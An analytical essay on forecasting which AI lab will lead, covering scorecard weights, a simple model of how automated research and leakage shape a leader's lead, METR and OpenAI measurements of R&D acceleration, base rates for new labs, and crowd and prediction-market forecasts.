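The two groups usually gave similar answers, and where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. Even the experts underestimated progress on a set of hard programming problems. Their median forecast for the best score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was five problems out of 15, so the jump is less dramatic than it sounds. The error is still a reason not to rely on a panel's estimate of how quickly a lab's position can change.

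### Weights or trends

A forecaster who sets weights by hand can use information with no history to extrapolate, such as a chief scientist's resignation or the rental of a rival's data center. This is useful when the lead has no trend, as with first place on the Artificial Analysis index in the autumn. A published scorecard also shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks Anthropic's shortage of data matters can change one number and see whether the answer changes.

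The weakness is that there is no firm basis for choosing the weights. Estimating them from experience would take many past races with known inputs and results, and there have been only a few. The author chose his weights when he could already see which lab would win under each, and any w above 1.75 gave the same pick. Nothing suggests bad faith, but a reader can't tell whether he reasoned his way to the weights or picked them to fit an opinion he already held.

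Forecasters who extrapolate a trend don't need to weight the factors, because past growth already reflects the combined effect of whatever talent, compute and product quality contributed to it. Epoch AI extrapolated revenue without explaining why Anthropic was growing faster, and its central date for the crossover was about four months too late. Someone who had lowered Anthropic's growth rate because it ranked last in compute would have predicted an even later date. Extrapolation worked as well as it did because both companies had reported revenue in dollars for at least a year. Forecasts of which lab will have the best model have no measure that stable.

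Hand-set weights are therefore easier to defend for model quality than for revenue, provided the forecaster publishes them with the ranks and gives a probability for each lab. To start estimating those probabilities, the forecaster could run the scorecard with many plausible weights and ranks. The share of runs that a lab wins shows how much of the pick comes from the evidence and how much from the weights, but it isn't the lab's probability of leading, because all the runs could omit the same important factor.

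## Whether automated research widens the leader's lead

FutureSearch gave extra weight to research automation because a lab with the best models can use them to speed up its research, which produces better models that speed it up further. The full version of this feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. If the loop is strong, the leading lab accelerates first and a challenger's chance of passing it shrinks. Forecasters who agree about today's leaderboards can still give a challenger very different chances because they disagree about how strong the loop is.

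### The case for a runaway leader

Automated research is a core part of the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*, and that forecast led FutureSearch to predict superhuman AI around 2031. The forecaster who made FutureSearch's January ranking later applied the same reasoning to six neolabs and concluded that their backers "do not believe in recursive self-improvement".

The neolabs have a tiny fraction of the money, chips and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. FutureSearch expects the best-equipped of them to have about a gigawatt of computing capacity at the end of 2028, a tenth of what OpenAI is building towards. Its median dates for the six neolabs to have a frontier model are all 2031 or later. If OpenAI and Anthropic succeed in automating research, they will probably have built superintelligence by then. Someone who expects a neolab to catch up must therefore think that progress at the big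 labs will slow, or that a different approach will win. FutureSearch calls this position "not illogical", but thinks it requires a narrow set of futures in which AI is hugely disruptive, but not for another ten years.

This argument goes too far as a claim about investors, because a neolab can repay its backers without reaching the frontier. FutureSearch itself thinks Thinking Machines might become a great business that way. The argument is stronger as a claim about which lab will lead, but it applies mainly to labs that are far behind. OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own to use for research, so the loop is a much weaker reason to think Anthropic will stay ahead of them.

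Revenue can strengthen the loop. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd points out that it pays for more compute, which keeps the cycle going. A lab that leads in both models and revenue, as Anthropic arguably did in late 2026, has better models to automate its research and more money to spend on compute.

### A simple model of the lead

A small model shows what the disagreement is about. Let G be the leader's lead in months of ordinary progress, where one month is what the follower achieves in a month through its own research. Let m be the leader's speed relative to the follower's. Let d be the share of the lead that leaks to the follower each month through published research, departing staff and the outputs of the leader's models. The lead then changes at this rate:

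dG/dt = (m − 1) − d × G

Suppose the leader is three months ahead and works one and a half times as fast as the follower. Without leakage, its lead grows by half a month every month and reaches nine months after a year. If 10% of the lead leaks away each month, the lead stops growing once it reaches five months, because the monthly loss then equals the half-month gain (0.5 / 0.1 = 5).

| Leader's speed (m) | Monthly leakage (d) | Lead at start | After one year | After two years |
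|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | None | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 3 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 1.5, rising to 2 and then 3 | 10% | 3 | 6.3 | 12.7 |

In the bottom row, the leader's speed advantage (m − 1) doubles every year. Leakage can contain a constant advantage but not one that keeps compounding. A forecaster who expects a runaway leader therefore has to believe that m will keep rising, not just that it is above 1 today.

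Leakage alone never puts the follower ahead, because it shrinks to nothing as the gap closes. In this model, the follower overtakes only if m falls below 1, although in practice one good release can still put a close follower ahead for a while.

In the model, m is also taken as given, although the follower has its own feedback loop. Suppose two labs have the same resources and each one's speed depends only on how good its own models are. A follower that starts three months behind then retraces the leader's path and stays three months behind, even though the difference in capability grows as both accelerate. The leader needs another advantage, such as more chips, to lengthen the delay. But a fixed delay may be enough if the first lab to reach some level of capability gains a lasting advantage, as FutureSearch seems to assume.

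### Where the leakage rate comes from

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar model to study whether rival countries could agree to pause AI development. The follower advances at speed a through its own research and also closes a share δ of the gap each month (10.6% in Gan's model). If the leader moves at a steady speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, the same result as above in different notation.

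That number is close to the 10% in the example, but Gan chose it to match two judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rather than measuring it. The group judged that the follower is about six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Its range for the lead is four to eight months. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the constant-speed version of Gan's formula gives leakage of about 24% a month for a four-month lead and about 7% for an eight-month lead. In the simple model with m at 1.5, the lead would settle at about two months with the higher rate and about seven with the lower.

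Gan's follower also depends much more on the leader. Leakage supplies 81% of its progress at the start, and at equal capability its own research would run at only 13% of the leader's pace. It needs 12 months to close a six-month lead because there is less left to copy as it gets closer, so more of its progress has to come from its own slow research. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Two labs that are both six months behind can therefore have very different chances of taking the lead, depending on how much of their progress comes from their own research.

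Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. In that case, no lab can get ahead, however good its models are at research. But real labs publish late and keep much of their work private.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how fast the leader is improving its models comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024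 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of the different causes add up, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's rate of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate.

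Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up for the year, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Outsiders could have missed the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, because the results from Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the trend. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included.

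Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The slow baseline is another reason for caution. METR's comparison period starts six months before the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models on three of the four measures it tried. Every leading lab now builds reasoning models, so Anthropic's rivals may have shared some of its acceleration.

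METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so the result is weak evidence about m. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gains 19, while a rival has gained 19 all along. Anthropic has accelerated 1.9-fold, but the two labs are now equally fast. METR also found a speed-up of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Dividing 1.9 by 1.4 doesn't give Anthropic's speed relative to other labs, because both figures compare a group of models with its own earlier trend, and the larger group includes Anthropic's models.

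Public scores suggest that m was well below 1.9 for Anthropic and OpenAI. If m had been 1.9 with no leakage, Anthropic would have gained almost 11 months of ordinary progress on OpenAI in a year, or about 13 points on Epoch AI's index at the frontier's recent pace. But the two labs were level on that index in late November. Perhaps OpenAI accelerated too, Anthropic started the year behind, or much of Anthropic's lead is in models that Epoch AI can't test.

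### What OpenAI's figures measure

In October 2026, AI agents used by OpenAI's researchers completed without help 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

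The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over to agents, not of all OpenAI's research. It can also fall when agents improve, if researchers respond by giving them harder work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome.

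Spending on agents has risen much faster than their success rate. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. In the November report the figure was $2,400, which fits the monthly doubling that Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. That pace can't last long, because after another year of it the median researcher would be using almost $10 million worth a day. Spending can also rise without speeding up research, as when a researcher runs ten agents on a problem that one could solve.

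Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate productivity from the amount of code merged. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found that every standard economic model he tried then implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He presented this as his own opinion, and some colleagues disagreed. The assumption about code quality is doubtful, since agents make it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. One reader of Kwa's note said that the reader's own team could test product ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before.

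These measures are easy to confuse because people use "acceleration" for growth in code, researchers' output and model capability. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration for its forecasters in terms of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic improvements. It still found signs that some of them understood the term differently.

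METR, OpenAI and Epoch AI have each measured some aspect of a leading lab, but none has compared that lab's speed with a follower's, so forecasters still have to guess the value of m.

### Why the leader might not pull away

Research needs chips as well as researchers. If quadrupling either one doubles the speed of progress, then agents that double researchers' output make progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The agents also compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details. A compute bottleneck would weaken the feedback loop from automated research, but it would help Google far more than a neolab, which also lacks chips.

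Followers can also rent the leader's models. Suppose Anthropic's best internal model lets it work at twice the unaided pace, while the version it sells lets a rival work at 1.6 times that pace. Before leakage, Anthropic gains 0.4 months on the rival each month, instead of the full month it would gain on an unaided rival. With 10% leakage, its lead settles at four months instead of ten. The leader's advantage depends on how much better its internal model is than the public one, so it can keep more of the benefit by delaying releases, though it then gives up sales. It can also guard its methods. Anthropic evidently thinks leakage is worth preventing, since it described its redactions in METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

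Some stages of research may resist automation. If agents did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. Agents are good at monitoring training runs, where the right answer is fairly clear, but OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what they did. OpenAI expects that "the overall pace of progress likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics". This limit can change, since agents' success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, but a speed-up can still stall for a while at any stage that people have to do.

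Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They expect rapid gains in capability to continue, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so they could accept it in full. They also think that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. If they are right, a lead in models will only slowly become a lead in revenue, and rivals will have time to respond.

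Researchers can test parts of this disagreement. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats the size of the boost to researchers as a crux. Its author would expect powerful AI much sooner if the boost proved far larger than he thought, and he guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect powerful AI later if the boost proved smaller. Measuring the boost at one lab would not show how much of it rivals also get.

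### Measuring the lead itself

The most direct way to test the two views would be to track the leader's lead, measured in months of ordinary progress. Every few months, someone would have to run the same private tests on the same day on each lab's best model, released or not. If the lead grows by more each time, leakage isn't containing the feedback loop. If it levels off or shrinks, a challenger that is already close still has a good chance of overtaking the leader. The narrowing gaps on public leaderboards can't settle this, because the leader may be holding back its best models.

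The lead is better measured in points on a stable index than in calendar months, which would hide most of the effect. In the scenario where the leader's advantage doubles every year, its lead grows from 3 to 12.7 months of ordinary progress in two years. But by then the leader is progressing so fast that it made that much progress in the last 4.6 calendar months, so its lead in calendar months grows only from 3 to 4.6.

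Even with good data, forecasters would need time to tell whether automated research is widening the lead. After one year, the compounding scenario and the one with a constant advantage differ by about two months of ordinary progress, or roughly two points on Epoch AI's index, which is within the uncertainty of many scores. After two years, they differ by about nine points. A growing lead also wouldn't prove that automated research caused it, since the leader might have bought more chips.

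Anthropic and OpenAI each already calculate a version of Epoch AI's index for their own models, and METR has worked inside both companies. To be comparable, the two versions would need to use the same tests and the same scale. The tests would also have to be harder, because the best models score close to the maximum on many of the current ones. The labs could publish the size of the gap without revealing the methods behind it.

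## How likely a new lab is to reach the frontier

Young companies have reached the frontier before. Anthropic was less than six years old at the start of December 2026, when it led in revenue and on the Artificial Analysis index. To estimate a new lab's chances, a forecaster can start with a base rate, the share of labs that succeeded among those that tried to reach the frontier. But few labs have tried, and the share depends heavily on which labs are included and what counts as success.

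### Nine labs that tried

The table covers nine labs that started in 2021 or later and aimed to reach the frontier. A lab counts as a success if it placed first, alone or tied, on an overall ranking of models.

| Lab | Founded | First place on an overall ranking | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Tied, February 2025 | 1 year 7 months |
| xAI | March 2023 | Arena, February 2025 | 1 year 11 months |
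| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Arena, March 2024 | About 3 years |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | No, but first in web development on Arena, July 2026 | |
| Mistral | April 2023 | No | |
| Inflection | 2022 | No, and Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024 | |
| Reflection | Early 2024 | No, first model 24 points below fifth place | |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | June 2024 | No, has released nothing | |
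| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | No, first model ranked 13th | |

Three of the nine succeeded. DeepSeek is the most marginal case, since its R1 model only "briefly matched" the best American one (The Next Web, 2026).

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition where o1 scored 79.2%, and 49.2% on a coding test where o1 scored 48.9%. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Part of the saving came from DeepSeek's own algorithms. Labs that are short of chips have more reason to try risky ideas that might save computing power, because their failed experiments waste less of it than those of a lab with much larger training runs.

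But OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models work, and Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google also produced most of the other big advances, such as the modern Transformer-based language model. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence that a small lab can cheaply match a new kind of model than that it can keep up afterwards. By March 2026, its best Arena score was 79 points below Anthropic's, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a gap at which users would prefer DeepSeek's answer about 39% of the time.

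xAI took the opposite route and spent heavily on chips. Epoch AI thinks its Grok 3 and Grok 4 models were probably inefficient for their size, yet Grok 3 reached first place on Arena within two years of the company's founding. In August 2026, Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on the Artificial Analysis index and just below Anthropic's best model, as Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported. Elon Musk predicted that the next version, due in three to four weeks, would "exceed all current models". In November, xAI's best score on the index was 35.5, while tenth place required 55.3, according to FutureSearch's *Will any Thinking Machines Lab model rank in the top 10*. Artificial Analysis had changed the index in between, which may explain some of the drop. It can't easily explain why Meta, which Axios had described as making a comeback alongside xAI, scored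 50.1 on the same version.

Anthropic was the slowest of the three to reach first place and the only one still near it at the end of November 2026. In 2021 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that Anthropic would become "a third pole of AGI research" within a year. The prediction was right about the company but wrong about the deadline, and State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which collects the report's past predictions and grades, lists it as a miss.

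### What the base rate depends on

The standard for reaching the frontier affects which labs succeed more than it affects the share that do. One possible test is whether a lab has done a training run with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest to date. Anthropic passes, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* lists xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers training at the frontier, so at least four of the nine labs pass. DeepSeek narrowly fails with R1, because Google's Gemini Ultra had used about 5×10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, roughly twelve times as much. The test therefore counts Inflection, which never had the best model and lost most of its staff, but excludes DeepSeek, which matched o1.

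If first place on a ranking for one skill is enough, Moonshot joins the original three and the success rate is again four in nine. If a lab must be first on the Artificial Analysis index at the start of December 2026, only Anthropic qualifies. If it must reach first place overall within two years of its founding, only xAI and DeepSeek succeeded among the eight labs that have existed that long. The ninth, Thinking Machines, has until February 2027.

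The other choice is which failures to count. People remember Mistral and Inflection because they were prominent, but the list could just as well include Adept, Reka, 01.AI, MiniMax, Poolside and Magic. All six started in 2021 or later with ambitious plans for general models or agents, and none has had the best model overall. Adding them lowers the rate from three in nine to three in fifteen, or 20%. Then leaving out SSI, Thinking Machines and Reflection, all less than three years old, raises it to three in twelve, or 25%.

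Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts over 40 neolabs that have raised $40 billion between them. None has topped an overall ranking, but most have had little time to do so, and some work on narrow problems. Counting them all as failures or leaving them out would make an estimate of a new lab's chances misleading.

A base rate of 20–33% may also be too high for a lab that starts today. DeepSeek and xAI entered in 2023, when the frontier was moving much more slowly than it has since late 2024. Entry has also become more expensive. FutureSearch (2026) noted when it set up its neolab forecasts in August that a new generation of frontier models requires training runs costing billions of dollars. But new labs can now raise much more money than Anthropic could in its first years. According to Radical Ventures, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before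 ChatGPT. SSI has raised about $8 billion without releasing anything.

### What the crowds expect

Metaculus has a question on how many new labs will become leading labs before 2030 and within two years of their founding. Its users have changed their minds twice about which answer is most likely.

| | Forecasters | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 14 | 43.8% | 37.9% | 11.5% |
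| November 2025 | 33 | 40.1% | 45.2% | 11.5% |
| June 2026 | 41 | 49.8% | 32.9% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from copies of Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024), and the third comes from the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other*. With so few forecasters, a handful of new forecasts can reverse the order, so the changes are weak evidence that informed opinion shifted.

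Because "0" and "1" share an answer option, the forecast also doesn't show how likely the crowd thinks it is that at least one new lab will lead. That chance was about 50% if nearly all of the 49.8% in June was for zero, and about 75% if it was evenly split between zero and one.

Metaculus users were fairly confident that China would have a frontier lab before 2026. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) opened the question *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* in May 2023. The crowd gave it an 83% chance, and it resolved Yes on 28 May 2024. The crowd gave an 85% chance to PeterWildeford's similar question about non-democracies. That question resolved Yes on the day Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, probably because of the release. Falcon was large but well short of GPT-4 in quality. Both questions used Metaculus' compute-based idea of a frontier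 lab, so forecasters could get either right without predicting that DeepSeek would match OpenAI.

The crowd's estimate for the total number of frontier labs implies slow entry. Four labs qualified in April 2023. In September 2025, users expected 5.6 at the end of that year (interval 4.2 to 7.7), and by November the estimate on dschwarz and colleagues' question was six. That would be a net gain of two in 32 months, though the net figure leaves out labs that joined and then dropped out, as Inflection did. Manifold's traders expected slightly more, 6.5, according to *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs*.

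The most optimistic crowd forecast comes from Manifold's *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* Traders put the chance at 60% in January 2025, then at 75% in February and 90% in April, after DeepSeek had released R1. The standard is demanding, since the model has to be first, tied for first, or clearly second. But this forecast needs the most care because "new" covers every organisation except OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral (which the rules call "Mixtral"), xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, so it would include Alibaba, which was founded in 1999.

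Traders also pointed out that if Meta released the best model with open weights, dozens of companies could adjust it slightly and share first place. The market's author agreed to exclude such models. When someone asked whether R1 already qualified, he called it "definitely a candidate" but wanted to see how it did on Arena first. The 90% is weak evidence about neolabs because it reflected confidence in a large group of companies, including several established Chinese ones, and to some extent confidence in how he would judge R1, which already existed.

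### Predictions that a Chinese lab takes first place

The 2025 State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on a major leaderboard within a year. DeepSeek's R1 had beaten OpenAI's o1 by fractions of a point on several tests, and State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* argued that when gaps are this small, overtaking becomes "a matter of release timing".

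The 2026 edition graded the prediction a hit because Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's web development ranking in July. A stricter judge would have graded it a miss, because the report's own explanation of the prediction had required broad capability and added that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". In the week of K3's web development win, IT之家 reported that K3 had also entered Arena's overall top ten for the first time, but it did not lead that ranking.

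Release timing can also hurt a challenger, because its rivals' next releases can push it back down. According to IT之家, K3 was still the best Chinese model on Arena's overall ranking in the week of 16 to 22 November, but it was in 22nd place with 1,488 points, while Google led with 1,527. Users would still have preferred K3's answer to the leader's about 44% of the time. A Chinese lab could plausibly hold first place for a week or two after a well-timed release, but it is much less likely to lead on a date fixed in advance.

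### FutureSearch's dates for six neolabs

FutureSearch has made the most detailed forecasts for individual new labs. It predicts when each of six new labs will first have a model in the top five of the Artificial Analysis index, or one that outside experts consider equally good. The brackets contain 80% intervals.

| Lab | Raised so far | Computing capacity, end of 2028 (gigawatts) | First frontier model |
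|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | About $8 billion | 0.29 (0.06–1.09) | April 2031 (November 2027 – July 2039) |
| Reflection | About $4.6 billion | 0.12 (0.01–0.6) | October 2031 (June 2028 – never) |
| Thinking Machines | Over $2 billion | 0.9 (0.15–1.8) | January 2032 (July 2028 – June 2041) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 0.16 (0.025–0.75) | October 2036 (August 2029 – never) |
| Discovery Loop | First round not closed | 0.21 (0.01–1.15) | January 2038 (June 2029 – never) |
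| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | 0.028 (0.003–0.21) | June 2039 (September 2030 – never) |

SSI ranks first because of its money and chips. In July 2026, Nvidia invested $5 billion in SSI and gave it priority access to Nvidia's next generation of hardware, which the companies say will increase SSI's computing power tenfold. Forecasters have almost no other evidence to judge it by. SSI has about 50 employees, and FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* gives a 40% chance that it will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

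Thinking Machines expects far more computing power, including a gigawatt of Nvidia systems that will start to arrive in early 2027. But it has a later forecast date for reaching the frontier because its models are public and its best one, Inkling 2 Small, scored 30.6 in November, almost 25 points below tenth place. Four of its six original co-founders have left. The company also sells a service for customizing models, with annualized revenue reportedly above $100 million. FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and Valuation* suggests that this commercial commitment reduces its chance of reaching the frontier.

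Reflection, by contrast, has about 230 staff but little computing power of its own. It rents chips from SpaceX for roughly $150 million a month on a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. All the money it has ever raised would cover about 31 months of rent and nothing else, so it needs a lot more to survive until its median date. Its first model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 on release in October, when fifth place required 54. FutureSearch observes that first models from new labs "essentially never top the global board". None of the three labs that succeeded did so with its first model, so Beam's low score is less discouraging than it looks.

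The other three labs have much later dates partly because they aren't trying to build the kind of model that the index ranks. Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop aims to automate experiments and may use other companies' models. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs reject the current approach. A lab can also be acquired before it reaches the frontier. FutureSearch counts an acquisition as "never", which helps explain why four of the six intervals have no end date. Nvidia was reportedly in talks in October to invest more in Reflection or buy it.

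These dates are less stable than their precision suggests. At different points in 2026, FutureSearch's median date for SSI has been early 2029, June 2030 and April 2031, while its median for Reflection moved earlier, from June 2034 to October 2031. FutureSearch has also published both 14% and 5% as the chance that Thinking Machines enters the top ten before 2028. A one-year gap between two labs' dates is therefore probably not meaningful.

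### Why investors back different approaches

Most neolabs have less money than OpenAI and plan to compete by doing something different. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) found that many were working on areas their founders thought the big labs had neglected. Radical Ventures, which has invested in several neolabs, describes the main approaches. AMI Labs and World Labs expect models trained on text to reach a limit, and want to train models on video and other data about the physical world. Ineffable expects systems that learn by trial and error in simulations to discover things people don't know. Others are working on models that keep learning after release, or that generate whole blocks of text at once.

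If one of these methods turns out to be much better, the leaders' experience with language models becomes less valuable and a newcomer has less to catch up on. Radical Ventures cites the precedent of OpenAI, which bet on making Transformer models larger before anyone had shown that this would work.

A new method may not be enough to take a new lab to the frontier, mainly because a large lab can copy it and apply more chips to it. Google invented the Transformer, and OpenAI got further with it. Epoch AI makes the same point about open models, whose methods are available to rich and poor labs. A new lab therefore needs secrecy or speed to keep its lead until it can buy enough computing power. SSI, for example, is very secretive. The new methods also may not work. FutureSearch gives a 21% chance that a world model, the type of model AMI is building, will beat the best language models on a recognised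 benchmark before 2028.

Investors can fund a neolab they expect to fail, so the size of their investments is poor evidence that anyone thinks a particular neolab is likely to succeed. Radical Ventures expects most neolabs to miss the frontier, and in its middle scenario a bigger company absorbs the team. Suppose investors put $40 billion into 40 labs and own a fifth of each. If one lab became worth $1.2 trillion, like Anthropic, their share would be worth $240 billion. Ignoring dilution, the years of waiting and any money from acquisitions, they would break even on average with a one in six chance of one such success, or about 0.4% per lab.

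### The chance that at least one arrives before 2030

FutureSearch describes the neolabs' chances of competing as "obviously low", but its own intervals imply better odds for the group than that phrase suggests. If we assume the probability rises steadily from 10% at the start of each interval to 50% at the median, we can calculate the chance for 1 January 2030.

For SSI, 41 months separate November 2027 from April 2031, and January 2030 comes 26 months into that period:

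10% + 40% × 26/41 ≈ 35%

The same calculation gives 27% for Thinking Machines. For Reflection, FutureSearch also published the date by which it sees a 25% chance, September 2029, and including that date gives 29%. A straight line from 10% to 50% also gives 29%, so assuming a steady rise looks reasonable for at least this lab.

If the three outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one lab succeeds would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.73 × 0.71, or about 66%. If they were fully dependent, so that Reflection and Thinking Machines could succeed only when SSI did, it would be 35%. Adding Ineffable and Discovery Loop, at about 12% and 13%, would raise the independent estimate to 74% and leave the dependent estimate at 35%.

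The three neolabs' chances of reaching the frontier are probably partly correlated, because the labs share some risks. SSI and Thinking Machines are both waiting for the same generation of Nvidia hardware, and all three labs would benefit if the leaders stopped improving. Suppose there is a 30% chance that progress at the big labs stalls, and that each neolab then has a 70% chance of reaching the frontier before 2030. To keep each neolab's overall chance at about 30%, its chance without a stall must be 13%. At least one neolab then succeeds 97% of the time with a stall and 34% of the time without one, for an overall chance of 53%.

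Each of the three labs has a 27–35% chance, close to the historical rate of three in nine or three in twelve, so FutureSearch is not unusually pessimistic about them, despite its tone. Its forecast dates imply a fair chance that a neolab will have a frontier model before 2031, which is hard to reconcile with its prediction that OpenAI or Anthropic will get to superintelligence before any neolab has "anything serious".

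None of this can be compared directly with the Metaculus question, which gives a lab only two years from its founding. If SSI reached the frontier in 2029, for example, FutureSearch would count it as a success but Metaculus would not. The two years have already passed for SSI and Reflection, and Thinking Machines has until February 2027, well before the start of its interval. Discovery Loop, the youngest, has until August 2028, and FutureSearch gives it only a 10% chance of reaching the frontier by June 2029.

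In June, the Metaculus crowd nevertheless put the chance of two or more new leading labs at about 50%. This doesn't necessarily contradict FutureSearch, because companies that don't exist yet can count if they are founded in time, and the standard for "leading" may be easier to meet than a place in the top five. Under a rule that accepts any training run within a factor of 100 of the record, a lab with enough money to rent chips could qualify in its first two years, even if few people would choose to use its model.

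## Prediction markets on the leading lab

Metaculus users risk only their reputation when they forecast, while traders on Polymarket and Kalshi can make money by correcting a bad price, which improves the forecast for everyone else. Whether this works for AI labs depends on how closely prices match probabilities and on whether traders know anything about the next leader that the current leaderboard doesn't show.

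### From a price to a probability

A contract has two prices. The bid is the most any buyer is offering, and the ask is the least any seller will accept. Analysts usually take the midpoint as the probability, according to a 2026 Asterisk article by the head of FutureSearch. Prediction Hunt's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* lists both prices, in cents, for Kalshi's year-end contracts in mid-May 2026.

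| | Bid | Ask | Midpoint | Midpoint scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 57 | 59 | 58 | 56.9% |
| Gemini (Google) | 17 | 19 | 18 | 17.6% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 16 | 18 | 17 | 16.7% |
| Grok (xAI) | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.9% |
| Total | 97 | 107 | 102 | 100% |

Only one of the five can win, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Trading keeps the sum of their prices near 100 cents. If the bids added up to 110 cents, a trader could sell all five contracts for $1.10 and never owe more than $1. If the asks added up to 90 cents and the list covered every possible winner, a trader could buy all five and be certain to collect $1. Neither trade is profitable at the prices in the table, so traders have no incentive to push the total closer to 100 cents.

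Published prices don't always add up to 100%. PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026) lists Polymarket's odds on 24 March for the end of June as 56.7% for Anthropic, 28.0% for OpenAI, 26.5% for Google and 5.2% for xAI, which total 116.4%. If traders could have sold at those prices, they would probably have removed such a large excess, so some of the figures may have been asking prices or old trades. Dividing each figure by the total gives Anthropic about 49%, which is a better estimate than the published 57%.

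### What distorts the price

Contrary Research's *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail* (2026) notes that the platforms charge a small fee on each contract. If the fee is one cent, a trader who thinks Claude's true chance is 59.5% gains nothing by buying at 59 cents, so the price can stay slightly wrong. An error of a cent or two hardly matters for a favourite priced at 58 cents, but it could be half the price of a 3-cent contract.

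Prices can mislead when there is little trading. In late July 2026, Orrery showed Polymarket's year-end contract on Google at 12 cents after $1,400 of trading and the one on OpenAI at 9 cents after $194. Contracts on two placeholders, "Company B" and "Company D", stood at 50 cents each. Nobody had traded them, so 50 cents was a default price and not a forecast that an unnamed company had an even chance of building the best model.

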